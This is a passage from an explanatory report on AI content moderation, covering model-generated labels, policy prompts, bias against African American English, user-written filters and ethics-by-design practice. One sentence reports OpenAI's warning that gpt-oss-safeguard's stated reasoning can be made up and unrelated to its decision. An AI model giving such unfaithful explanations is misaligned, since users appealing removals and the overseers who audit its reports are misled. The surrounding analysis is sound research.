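Classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels performed better than those trained on crowd workers' labels in three of the four cases, the exception being German BERT. Both methods also need human labels for evaluation, which cost about $100. Including these, using GPT-5.2 reduces the total cost from $416 to about $128, or by roughly two thirds, which is a smaller proportional saving than the table's figures give. Each of the crowd workers' training labels came from a single worker, and a vote of three might have produced a better classifier at a higher price.

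On average, classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged 2.13 comments for every hostile one they missed. The ratio was almost the same with GPT-5.2's labels (2.15) but higher with Qwen3.5's (3.23). Classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when they were wrong. Their confidence was above 90% in 11–30% of errors with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's, compared with 2–14% with human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain posts to reviewers would therefore catch fewer of these classifiers' errors.

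The models disagreed with the crowd much more on some topics than they did on average. GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as anti-immigrant 49 percentage points more often than the crowd did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. These comments were too few to noticeably affect the overall scores, so a classifier could look accurate while wrongly flagging many people who argue for stricter borders. The wording of the task also affected the labels. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2 exceeded the crowd's rate of anti-immigrant labels by 28.7 points when it answered one combined question, but by 0.7 points when it answered two questions.

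All these comparisons treat the crowd's judgement as correct. The six annotators were mostly white, all lived in Germany and had not been screened for their political views. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a more diverse panel might have labelled the contested topics differently. An independent expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of 120 comments, which suggests that the labels were reasonably reliable, but immigrants might still have distinguished criticism from hostility differently.

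### One post under four versions of a policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models trained to apply whatever written policy a platform supplies. They are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them on their own hardware. The larger model fits on a single high-end graphics processor, according to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, a developer of open-source safety tools, recommends dividing a policy prompt into four parts: instructions for answering, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and short borderline examples.

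Each part can change the outcome. Suppose a user writes: "A man on the bus called us Polish vermin. English vermin, more like." The table shows how a careful reader would apply four successive versions of a policy to this post.

| Version of the policy | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Defines hate speech as comparing people to animals because of their religion or sexuality | Allowed |
| Adds nationality to the definition | Violation |
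| Adds an exception for posts that quote abuse in order to report or oppose it | Allowed |
| Adds an example, marked as a violation, in which someone quotes an insult and then returns it | Violation |

The example applies the exception only to the quotation and leaves the reply subject to the ban, although the exception seems to cover the whole post, since the user is reporting abuse. The example's writer has decided that a target of abuse who replies with abuse breaks the rule. Another team could mark the same example as allowed, and the policy would be just as clear.

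A model may not apply the policy as carefully as this. The guide therefore advises policy writers to avoid vague words such as "usually", state which rule takes priority and send unclear cases to a human reviewer. It also reports that policies of 400–600 tokens (words or parts of words) worked better in early tests, although the models can handle about 10,000. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* counts 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. A platform with a policy as long as Meta's would have to shorten it or split it up, and dropping an exception could change the outcome for posts like the one above.

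### How accurately current models apply a policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, published in September 2026, tested recent models on real Bluesky posts, including their images. The table shows the results for 1,000 random posts when the models received the fullest version of the policy. The researchers judged 2.7% of these posts harmful.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
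| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

All four models found far more of the harmful posts than Bluesky had, but Bluesky flagged nothing that the researchers considered harmless. More than two thirds of GPT-5.6's flags were wrong. The sample had only about 27 harmful posts, so one post changes recall by nearly four percentage points, and small differences between the models mean little.

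Giving the models detailed rules, rather than only a list of labels and short definitions, roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so these rules came from Hive, the company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels. Models that received past moderation decisions instead of rules did about as well (an F1 of 0.59 for Gemini 3.5), but took about three times as long, or over six times as long for the open-weight models.

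Specialised safety models are not necessarily better at this. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Llama Guard was trained on a fixed list of harms, which seems to have made it harder to adapt to a different policy.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to avoid this problem. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once, and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general-purpose model from the same year, scored 43.2%. A text counts as correct only if its label under every policy is right. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent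 errors, would therefore classify only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of texts correctly.

OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models. It uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal version examines. Posts that the small classifiers do not select never reach the policy prompt, so any bias in the classifiers' training labels still affects the result.

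### Different models, different verdicts

A platform that changes its model may unintentionally change its rules. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective API) on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. They built the hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with a group, an insult and, in most cases, a call for exclusion or harm. Because every group received the same insults, any difference in scores between groups came from the group's name. Newer models have since replaced most of these systems, so the scores do not describe current ones.

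On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For hate against "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 for Mistral's. The systems agreed more about hate based on sexual orientation, race or gender than about hate based on education or class.

Some of these differences are smaller than they look, because the systems use the scale differently. OpenAI's service appeared to flag sentences that scored above 0.40, and Mistral's appeared to flag those above 0.629, so the average score for "woke people" was high enough to be flagged on both services.

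Other disagreements were real. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.855 to 0.998 to positive sentences containing racial slurs, such as those calling the targeted group "great people", while OpenAI's service gave them 0.018 to 0.142. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03. A platform could reasonably want either result, but it should choose the rule itself instead of leaving the choice to a supplier.

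Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, so they measured the models' default judgements. Giving models a shared policy should bring their verdicts closer together, but the Bluesky test suggests that it does so only partly. With the full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 scored 0.78 on a kappa-like measure of agreement for posts that Bluesky had moderated. When one called a post rude and the other called it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 the exceptions.

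### Does policy prompting remove annotator bias?

The argument for policy prompting is that it replaces annotators' unwritten assumptions with the platform's rule. If nobody labels training data for the task, no annotator can teach the system that swearing in AAE is offensive. Publishing the prompt, like publishing guidelines, also lets users object to the rule. Detailed rules improved results in the Bluesky test, which supports this argument because it shows that a policy's content affects current models' output.

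Policies are also quicker to change than training data. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, point out that a team that trains a model on labelled examples may have to relabel them when a guideline changes, which is often impractical. A team that uses a prompt can edit a sentence instead. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, reply that the team still has to write and test the new wording, so the change takes longer than it seems.

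A third advantage is that models do not get tired, but they can repeat the same misreading thousands of times. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) found that models gave nearly identical explanations when asked about the same post three times, even though many of their answers were wrong.

#### Judgements that fill the gaps

Where a policy leaves gaps, a model relies on what it learned in training. In pretraining, it learns to predict large amounts of text, which may include little of some dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research which found that African American English (AAE) made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major pretraining datasets, partly because filters removed it disproportionately. In preference training, developers adjust the model towards answers that people prefer, often using a second model to score them. Such scoring models were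 about 4% less accurate on average for texts in AAE. These findings point to a likely source of bias, but they do not measure how often a current model wrongly flags AAE under a detailed policy.

Chance and Chang tested more directly whether eight language models could tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones, using the 300 posts labelled by the Black, LGBTQ and women annotators described earlier. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all released in 2024. Their overall kappa with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every model agreed with the majority less often than expected by chance.

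The annotators had barely agreed with each other about the n-word either, so the gold labels partly explain this failure. That disagreement does not explain why WildGuard, a safety model, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. However, its developers designed it mainly to check chatbot requests, not social media posts.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but reduced it for Llama 3.1. The F1 of ShieldGemma, an open-weight classifier from Google, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy stated that reclaimed language was not a violation. But the exception worked less well than this gain suggests, because the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.06 for derogatory uses as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The exception mostly made the model more lenient, much as a higher threshold would have done.

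Political framing can also influence models' decisions. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B with left-wing and right-wing personas, and the models detected more of the hate aimed at their persona's own side. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found that models with more safety training resisted such personas better and were more accurate (69.0% compared with 64.1%), though they caution that safety training alone may not explain the difference. These experiments show that personas can sway models, but not which way models lean by default. Platforms have little reason to assign a political persona, so the border-control result for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, which were not asked to take a side, is more relevant to them.

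There is less evidence on differences between languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with exam questions in a chat setting. The larger model's best scores were 84.4% in French and 60.2% in Yoruba. It will probably also moderate Yoruba less accurately, but the test did not measure that. The functional tests in South-East Asian languages described earlier did measure moderation, and found gaps between languages for OpenAI's o3 and a DeepSeek model.

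#### Small changes in wording

Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 2,115 descriptions of playlists that users had requested. They rewrote the moderation policy in several styles while keeping its meaning almost the same. The model was 78.90% accurate with a version that had altered punctuation and 78.97% accurate with a more concise one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the two versions led to different decisions about some requests.

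Two equally accurate prompts can still produce different decisions on many posts. If each gets 79% of posts right, their decisions could be identical, or their errors could fall on entirely different posts, in which case their decisions would differ on 42% of all posts. Users whose posts change status because of a comma in the prompt would have no way of knowing the cause. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several wordings and recording every change to the prompt. Their experiment would be worth repeating with a current model, which may be less sensitive to wording.

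A model's written explanation does not prove what caused its decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include made-up content that does not reflect the policy it was asked to interpret. A user who appeals a removal could receive a plausible reason that had little to do with why the content was removed.

#### People still supply the answers

People must also judge whether a model's decisions are correct. The Bluesky scores depend on the judgements of three researchers, the TikTok scores on those of six crowd workers, and the OpenAI scores on the company's own gold labels. If those people misinterpret a dialect, a model that interprets it correctly will score lower, and the team may edit the policy until the model makes the same mistake.

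Human labels can return through the prompt as well. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, leave the official policy unchanged and add a list of rules learned from 240 to 480 labelled examples. A language model studies the errors made under the policy and drafts rules to correct them. Each rule states when it does not apply, and the model that judges posts checks exceptions before violations. The system then tests whether a rule does more good than harm:

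change in accuracy = (errors corrected − correct decisions reversed) / number of examples

For example, a new exception might correct 30 errors in 300 posts but reverse 12 correct decisions, a net accuracy gain of 6 percentage points. The system would then rewrite the rule to avoid those reversals. The learned rules raised F1 by 4.2 to 11.1 points across two hate speech datasets and one of contract terms. They also reduced false positive rates for posts or clauses associated with particular subgroups by up to 24.1 points.

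These gains suggest that many posts are wrongly flagged because the policy does not state the exceptions that cover them. But one of the datasets was HateXplain, where researchers had found many doubtful labels among the errors they examined. If annotators wrongly labelled harmless posts as hateful, the system could turn their mistake into a written rule, though a moderator could then find and delete it.

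Policy prompting therefore removes only one source of annotator bias, the task-specific training labels, and makes part of the rule easier to inspect. The model's earlier training and the people who write and test the policy still affect the result.

Neumann and colleagues object to language models' errors and also to their effect on communities that moderate themselves. Volunteers in these communities discuss hard cases and revise their rules as a result. If a model takes over those cases, the volunteers lose practice and may start writing rules that suit the model instead of the community. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot be held responsible for a removal. This is an argument about good governance rather than a finding from a trial, and a large platform could not have people discuss every post. The argument is strongest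 for appeals and disputed cases, where discussion is most likely to change a rule.

### Filters that users write

Platforms could avoid some of these disputes by letting people decide what they see. One Black user could hide every post containing the n-word while another kept them all. Language models make such filters easier to create because users can describe what they want in ordinary words instead of listing banned terms.

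Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, developed a method for writing prompts. A user describes the unwanted content and labels a few examples on which the model gives inconsistent answers. The system turns this into a prompt with a short description, rules for what to catch and what to leave, and four examples. When the user finds mistakes, the system groups them into patterns and proposes edits to the prompt, which the user can accept or reject. To make the results more stable, it classifies each batch of comments five times in different orders and takes a majority vote.

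In a laboratory experiment, all 16 participants preferred revising filters this way to using a fully automatic method, and filters from both methods performed about equally well. Ten YouTube creators then used a tool based on the revision method for three weeks to sort the comments on their videos. All ten built working filters, and six kept using the tool or said they were interested in doing so. The trial shows that motivated people can write useful filters, but it was too small and short to establish whether ordinary users would maintain theirs or whether the filters treat different groups of commenters fairly.

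Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which some users worried that opaque filters would create echo chambers, and creators feared losing legitimate comments and damaging their reputations. Readable rules make mistakes easier to find, but people can also write one that hides all disagreement. A creator who deletes whatever the filter catches also decides for the whole audience, which again imposes one rule on everybody, though on a smaller scale.

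Personal filters also make the targets of abuse responsible for avoiding it. They can hide a threat from the person it names, but everyone else can still read it and might act on it. A platform would still need common rules for threats, published home addresses and incitement. Filters are better suited to rudeness, swearing and reclaimed slurs, because people disagree about what they want to read and a post can be hidden from one person without silencing its author.

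## What ethics by design asks of developers

Many of the faults described so far were in the data before training, but researchers often found them years later, after classifiers had learned from them. Supporters of ethics by design want developers to look for such faults earlier by treating ethical questions as ordinary development work from the first decision about what to build.

The case for ethics by design rests on argument and professional guidance rather than measurement. The main proposals for abuse detection do not compare teams that used the approach with teams that did not, so they cannot show how many wrongful removals it prevents. Experiments do support some of the techniques they recommend, such as asking annotators to compare posts.

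### From value sensitive design to European guidance

Ethics by design is related to an older approach, value sensitive design, which the American researcher Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards. Developers who use it ask which values are at stake and for whom, study how people behave with the technology, and examine how its technical features help or hinder those values. They consider everyone the technology affects, including people who never use it. For a hate-speech filter, that includes someone attacked in a post on a forum they have never visited.

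Ethics by design can lead a team to consider alternatives to removing posts. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe designs in which abuse remains possible but takes more effort than civil behaviour. For example, when players of the online game League of Legends had to opt in before chatting with opponents, negative conversations became significantly less common and positive ones increased.

The phrase "ethics by design" spread in Europe in the late 2010s, by analogy with "privacy by design", which means building data protection into a system from the start. In a 2019 resolution, the European Parliament said that any AI model in use should have ethics by design. *Ethics by Design*, a recommendation from the EU-funded research project SHERPA, warned that researchers in EU programmes lacked guidance on the particular problems AI raises. Brandt Dainow and Philip Brey drew on SHERPA and a related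 project, SIENNA, for their November 2021 guidance, which the European Commission had requested. The document carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance, and applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, do not have to follow it.

Dainow and Brey start with six principles, including fairness, privacy and human oversight. They turn these into requirements and assign tasks to six phases of development: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, data collection, detailed development and testing.

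A team building a moderation filter would apply the fairness principle in every phase. While setting objectives, it would ask whether the filter could disadvantage some groups, and consult people from those groups. It would then budget for the necessary checks and design a record of where its data came from. During data collection, it would assume that the data was biased until tests showed otherwise. During development, it would run counterfactual tests on the model, such as swapping identity terms. If the finished filter worked but failed a fairness requirement, the team would have to treat the failure as seriously as a software bug and fix it before calling the system complete.

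Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi had applied ethics by design to abuse detection a year earlier, in 2020. Their proposal is much narrower than the Commission's guidance and more concrete, because it changes the questions annotators answer.

### Subject first, severity second

Annotators usually decide whether a post is abusive, or which kind of abuse it contains. Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi replace this with two steps. Annotators first record what or whom every post is about, including posts that aren't abusive. The same or other annotators then rank the posts within each category by severity.

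A post about people is "personal" unless it refers to them by an identity term, in which case it goes into a category for the group the term names. Things associated with a group, such as Islam or a Pride parade, have separate categories, because criticism of a religion can resemble an attack on its followers without being one. A post can belong to several categories. The table paraphrases the paper's examples and includes the paper's invented severity scores, from 0 (least abusive) to 1.

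| Post | Subject | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Calls being transgender a mental illness and says the military has no place for such people | People, transgender | 0.8 |
| Explains what "transgender" means | People, transgender | 0.0 |
| Says that Islam needs a reformation | Entities, Islam | 0.2 |
| Swears about a bad film | Entities, other | 0.5 |
| Swears at the reader and tells them to burn in hell | People, personal | 0.9 |

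Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi change how the task is defined because the usual categories, such as threats, insults and hate speech, overlap. Annotators disagree about the boundaries, and researchers who draw them differently produce datasets that cannot be combined. If annotators instead rank texts by severity, they do not have to decide where acceptable speech ends, and each platform can set that limit itself.

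Ethics by design also changes how developers collect data. For each group, the recommended approach is to search with friendly and neutral terms as well as abusive ones, spread the search over time so that one news event does not dominate, and add random posts. Fixing a skewed collection later is harder, because training cannot recover harmless posts that nobody collected.

Developers can use the subject categories to spot such a skew before training. Suppose 2,000 of a team's 10,000 posts are abusive, an unremarkable overall share of 20%. The subject labels show that 800 of the posts are about gay people and that 600 of those, or 75%, are abusive. To bring that share down to 20%, the team would need another 2,200 harmless posts about gay people.

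Dixon and colleagues made a similar correction using a list of words. Subject labels assigned by people can handle ambiguous terms better, because an annotator will not file a post about black coffee under race. They can also cover posts that refer to a group without naming it, if the guidelines allow that. After training, the team can use the same categories to compare the model's error rates for posts about different groups.

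However, the categories describe whom a post is about, not who wrote it. A friendly message in African American English (AAE) about last night's concert would go under "other", together with similar messages in every other dialect. If the model wrongly flagged many such messages, comparing the categories would not reveal that the writers were mostly AAE speakers. A team worried about dialect would have to record it separately.

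Sorting posts by subject first also lets the team choose suitable annotators for the second step. Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi recommend that members of a targeted group help label the posts about that group, or that trained specialists do so when this is not feasible. They warn that annotators may find abuse aimed at their own community especially distressing, and that dividing people into categories can reinforce stereotypes. They had not tested the framework when they proposed it.

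### How comparative annotation works

Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi recommend best-worst scaling, a technique from marketing research, for the severity ranking. An annotator sees four posts, A, B, C and D, and picks the most severe and the least severe. If the annotator picks A as the most severe and D as the least, those two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

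Comparing every pair directly would be impractical. A collection of 6,000 posts contains almost 18 million pairs. With best-worst scaling, about 12,000 sets of four are enough for each post to appear in eight different sets. The score is simple to calculate:

score = (times picked as most severe − times picked as least severe) / times shown

If annotators see a post eight times and pick it as most severe five times and least severe once, it scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. With only eight judgements, one annotator can move the score by 0.125 by changing a single answer from "most severe" to neither, so researchers usually show each set of posts to several people.

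The best evidence for the method comes from research on single words and short phrases. In *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 terms were. Some used a nine-point rating scale and others used best-worst scaling, with the same total number of annotations for each method. The researchers then measured split-half reliability by randomly dividing each method's annotations into two halves, calculating scores from each half and checking how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

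The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95. The gap was widest for positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. When the same worker rated a term twice on the rating scale, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

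Collecting fewer annotations does not necessarily take less time. According to research cited in *Baby Bear* (2024), best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as choosing a category. If the same ratio applied to rating scales, collecting 30% as many annotations would take 1.35 times as long. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people compared image captions faster than they rated them, so the time needed probably depends on the task and on how many items people compare at once.

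*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) applied best-worst scaling to abuse. 725 US crowd workers compared 6,000 Reddit comments in sets of four, with six people judging each set. Split-half reliability was 0.88, which is high for long and often ambiguous comments. However, the study did not include a rating scale, so it does not show that comparisons are more reliable than ratings for abuse.

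The researchers ranked offensiveness without first sorting comments by subject, and words such as "gay", "trans" and "black" still appeared more often in offensive comments than in supportive ones. When they replaced all identity terms with a neutral marker, the best model's predictions were almost as accurate (a correlation of 0.883 instead of 0.886). They concluded that the models did not benefit from the link between identity terms and offensiveness. That is encouraging, but an average over all comments could hide errors on the few harmless ones that mention a particular group.

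Like a high kappa, high split-half reliability does not prove that the result is fair. Comparisons reduce the effect of an annotator who finds everything offensive, since that person must still choose a least severe post, but they do not remove a selective bias. Suppose an annotator mistakes friendly AAE for hostility and sees one such post beside three other friendly posts. The annotator will pick it as the most severe every time, and it will end up with a high score.

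### Where a ranking cannot draw the line

A score from best-worst scaling describes a post's place among the other posts in the collection, so it cannot tell a platform what to remove. Suppose that a share q of the collection is less severe than a given post, and that annotators always choose correctly. The post is the most severe in its set if all three others are milder, which has probability q³, and the least severe if all three are worse, which has probability (1 − q)³. Its expected score is therefore:

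expected score = q³ − (1 − q)³

A post in the exact middle has an expected score of 0. If the team then doubles the collection by adding only milder posts, q rises to 0.75 and the expected score rises to 0.41. A platform that removes everything above 0.4 would now remove the post, even though the post and the rule haven't changed.

Ranking each subject category separately also makes scores hard to compare across categories. Suppose posts about Muslims on some forum are often violent and posts about Christians are mostly mild. The insult "they are all liars" might be worse than 20% of the posts about Muslims and 80% of the posts about Christians. Its expected score would then be −0.50 when aimed at Muslims and 0.50 when aimed at Christians. If the forum used one threshold for both, it would give less protection to the group that received worse abuse. Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi warn that the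 absolute values of the scores mean nothing. To put the categories on a common scale, a team would need some sets that mix posts from different categories and some annotators who judge several categories.

A severity score can also fail to show whether a comment breaks a rule. In *Ruddit*, a probably sarcastic comment about murdering terrorists' families scored 0.5, while a rude question about a peace treaty scored 0.521. No single cut-off could remove the first and keep the second. A calm message that reveals someone's home address might score lower than both.

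Developers could instead ask annotators about the content directly. Annotators of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it dehumanised its target or supported violence. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that the corpus has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) explains that a statistical model combines the answers into a single score and adjusts for how lenient each annotator is. A platform would still have to choose a cutoff score, but it could see whether comments near the cutoff tended to contain insults or calls for violence.

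Language models can make comparisons too. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Akben and Satko had a model compare texts in a tournament and turned the results into harmfulness scores. This method detected hate speech and microaggressions more accurately than asking a model for a verdict. The scores are still relative, so people have to decide which scores justify removal.

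### Eight principles applied to one forum

A team needs more than a labelling method to build a working filter. Kiritchenko and colleagues organise their survey of abuse detection around eight principles that Harvard researchers identified in 36 documents on AI ethics. These are fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability, safety and security, human control of the technology, the professional responsibility of developers and the promotion of human values.

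Three kinds of document help a team put these into practice. A data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describes the language in a dataset, the people who wrote it and the people who labelled it. A datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed the same year, explains why and how a dataset was created, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model's intended uses, its performance for different groups and the uses its developers advise against. Mitchell and colleagues used a card for Perspective API as their example.

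Suppose a team wants to build a hate-speech filter for its music forum, where members post 20,000 comments a day. Many members write in African American English, and the lyrics they quote often contain the n-word. The table shows one way to apply the principles.

| Stage | Decision | People to consult | Record | Result that stops release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether to build a filter, and what a flag will do | Moderators and members whom hate speech targets | Statement of purpose and alternatives | A less intrusive measure would be enough |
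| Rule | What counts as hate speech, including in lyrics | Members who use reclaimed slurs and members who object to them | Published rule, with reasons | Trained annotators cannot apply the rule consistently |
| Data | Which posts to collect | Members whose posts the team would use, and a privacy specialist | Datasheet, and the part of the data statement about writers | Nearly all the posts about one group are abusive |
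| Labels | Who labels the posts, and how to merge their answers | Fluent AAE speakers and members of targeted groups | Guidelines, and the part of the data statement about annotators | No annotator understands a dialect common on the forum |
| Model | Which model and threshold to use | Moderators and outside testers | Model card | Wrongful flags exceed the limit for any group |
| Use | Who can overrule the filter, and how members appeal | Members who have had posts flagged | Log of decisions, appeals and changes | Moderators cannot keep up with reviews and appeals |

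The filter's purpose depends partly on the workload. Reading 20,000 comments a day at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours, so the volunteer moderators cannot read them all. The team decides that the filter will send flagged comments to a moderator. If it flags 3% of comments and each review takes a minute, the moderators will need ten hours a day. If they have only two, most flags would go unreviewed, or the team would feel pressure to start removing comments automatically. Moderators would then have little real control, and the team should discover this before it writes any code.

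The rule on lyrics falls under the promotion of human values because it affects free expression and members' equal dignity. Consulting Black members may not settle it, since they may disagree, as the annotators Chance and colleagues recruited did about the n-word. The team can still choose a rule and publish its reasons. Several trained annotators then apply the draft to the same trial posts. If they disagree mostly about quoted lyrics, the team should rewrite that part before collecting data.

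Privacy matters most when the team collects posts. Kiritchenko and colleagues note that researchers have usually gathered public posts without users' explicit consent, and have sometimes inferred details such as gender and location. A forum can ask its own members for consent, and can delete a post from the dataset when the user deletes it from the forum. Hada and colleagues released only the comments' IDs, so later researchers have to download the text from Reddit and cannot get comments that users have deleted.

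Hada and colleagues' data statement also shows how little a team may know about its annotators. The researchers knew only that their 725 crowd workers lived in the United States, so readers cannot tell whether any of the workers understood AAE. The forum's team could give annotators a short AAE comprehension test and report the results without publishing anybody's race.

When the team tests the model for fairness, it needs enough posts to rule out false positive rates it considers too high. Suppose the filter flags none of 50 harmless AAE posts. If it wrongly flagged 6% of such posts in general, the chance of this result would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so the team can rule out rates above roughly 6% but not a rate of 3%. To rule out rates above 1% by the same standard, the team would need to test about 300 harmless posts and find none flagged. It should therefore set the highest acceptable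 rate and the number of posts before it sees any results.

Safety and security require different tests, because some users will try to get round the filter. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite research in which replacing or repeating vowels lowered Perspective's scores for toxic comments. The team could misspell its hateful test posts in similar ways and delay the release if the filter missed many more of them. The filter's model card should say that the team tested it for sending comments to moderators on this forum, not for banning users or for use elsewhere.

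Once the filter is running, transparency means telling members which rule a flagged post may have broken. Accountability requires a named person with the authority to switch the filter off. The Santa Clara Principles, minimum standards for moderation proposed by academics and civil society organisations, also call for reasons for each removal and a meaningful chance to appeal. Developers need to monitor the filter after launch because slang changes, and AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) counts monitoring as part of ethics by design, alongside design and development.

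### When principles are vague or conflict

The team could mention all eight principles in its documents without setting any thresholds. "Fairness" might mean equal false positive rates across groups or flags that are equally likely to be correct across groups, and a filter often cannot achieve both. Some of Dainow and Brey's requirements are too broad for any filter to meet literally. For example, they require that a system not negatively affect the interests of relevant groups, but every filter makes mistakes that harm somebody. The published document also includes what looks like a reviewer's request for recommendations tailored to different kinds of data, apparently left in by accident.

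Dainow and Brey could reply that their guidance has to cover loan decisions and appointment systems as well as forums, so it must leave the details to each team. This is reasonable if the team then sets a standard it can fail to meet, such as "no more than 2% of harmless posts flagged in any group". But the principle of fairness does not determine that figure, so the team has to use its own judgement, and another team could defend 1% or 5%.

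Conflicts between principles are harder to resolve. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 30 more hateful posts a day but wrongly flag 200 more harmless ones. Kiritchenko and colleagues are right that protecting people from abuse also protects their freedom to speak, but developers still have to decide whether catching the 30 is worth flagging the 200. Fairness can also conflict with privacy, because checking for racial bias requires some information about race. Publishing every detail of a rule helps honest members follow it but also makes it easier for hostile members to evade.

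A different design can ease some of these trade-offs. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe a proposal to quarantine suspicious messages. The software warns the sender and the recipient, and the recipient decides whether to read the message. If the filter is wrong, the message is delayed rather than lost. This suits private messages better than public threats, which other people may act on even if the target never reads them.

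### Token consultation and paperwork

Developers can easily fake consultation by choosing a model first, then inviting a few community members to a meeting and reporting that they have engaged the community. Kiritchenko and colleagues recommend paying participants fairly and involving affected groups in setting priorities, including whether to build a system at all. They cite a project by Arora and colleagues, who interviewed women journalists about harassment on Twitter and then involved them in collecting and labelling the data.

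If the team cannot name one decision that consultation changed, the meetings probably made little difference. A panel of members with the power to delay the launch would be a stronger safeguard, although it might not represent everyone the filter affects. Members of small groups could be outvoted on the panel, just as they are when a majority vote decides a label.

Developers can also document a problem instead of fixing it. A team might release the filter with a model card that accurately reports that it wrongly flags 15% of harmless AAE posts. Other developers could then decide not to adopt the model, and members could use the card to support complaints, but the card would not prevent any wrongful flags. The stopping rules in the table matter because they connect each record to a decision. They work only if somebody has the authority to enforce them when a deadline is close, and interviews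 and company disclosures are better evidence of whether that happens than guidance is.

### Deciding not to automate

A team can complete every step and still have good reason not to release the filter. Dainow and Brey say that a project should not proceed if its aim is fundamentally incompatible with their principles. That test will rarely rule out a hate-speech filter, because reducing hate speech is a respectable aim. The better reason not to build one is usually that it would work too badly for some of the people it affects, or that the forum does not need it.

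If the music forum had only 2,000 comments a day, reading them all would take about five and a half hours. Several volunteers could share the work, and they would know the members and their slang better than a general-purpose model would. But the volunteers would read more abuse, which can harm their mental health, and hateful posts might stay up overnight while nobody was on duty.

The team could also limit the software to sorting comments, so that volunteers read the most worrying ones first, or to asking members to confirm that they want to post something that looks hostile. A mistaken warning would add only one click. But if the software wrongly flagged AAE as hostile, members who write in AAE would have to make that click far more often than others, so the team would still need to test the software on their posts.

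## Evidence from practice: interviews, company disclosures and legal duties

A team can document every stage of ethics by design without changing what it builds. Researchers have therefore asked developers, annotators and moderators how they work. Companies publish some figures on their mistakes, and courts and regulators can require them to disclose more.

### Looking for misuse before building

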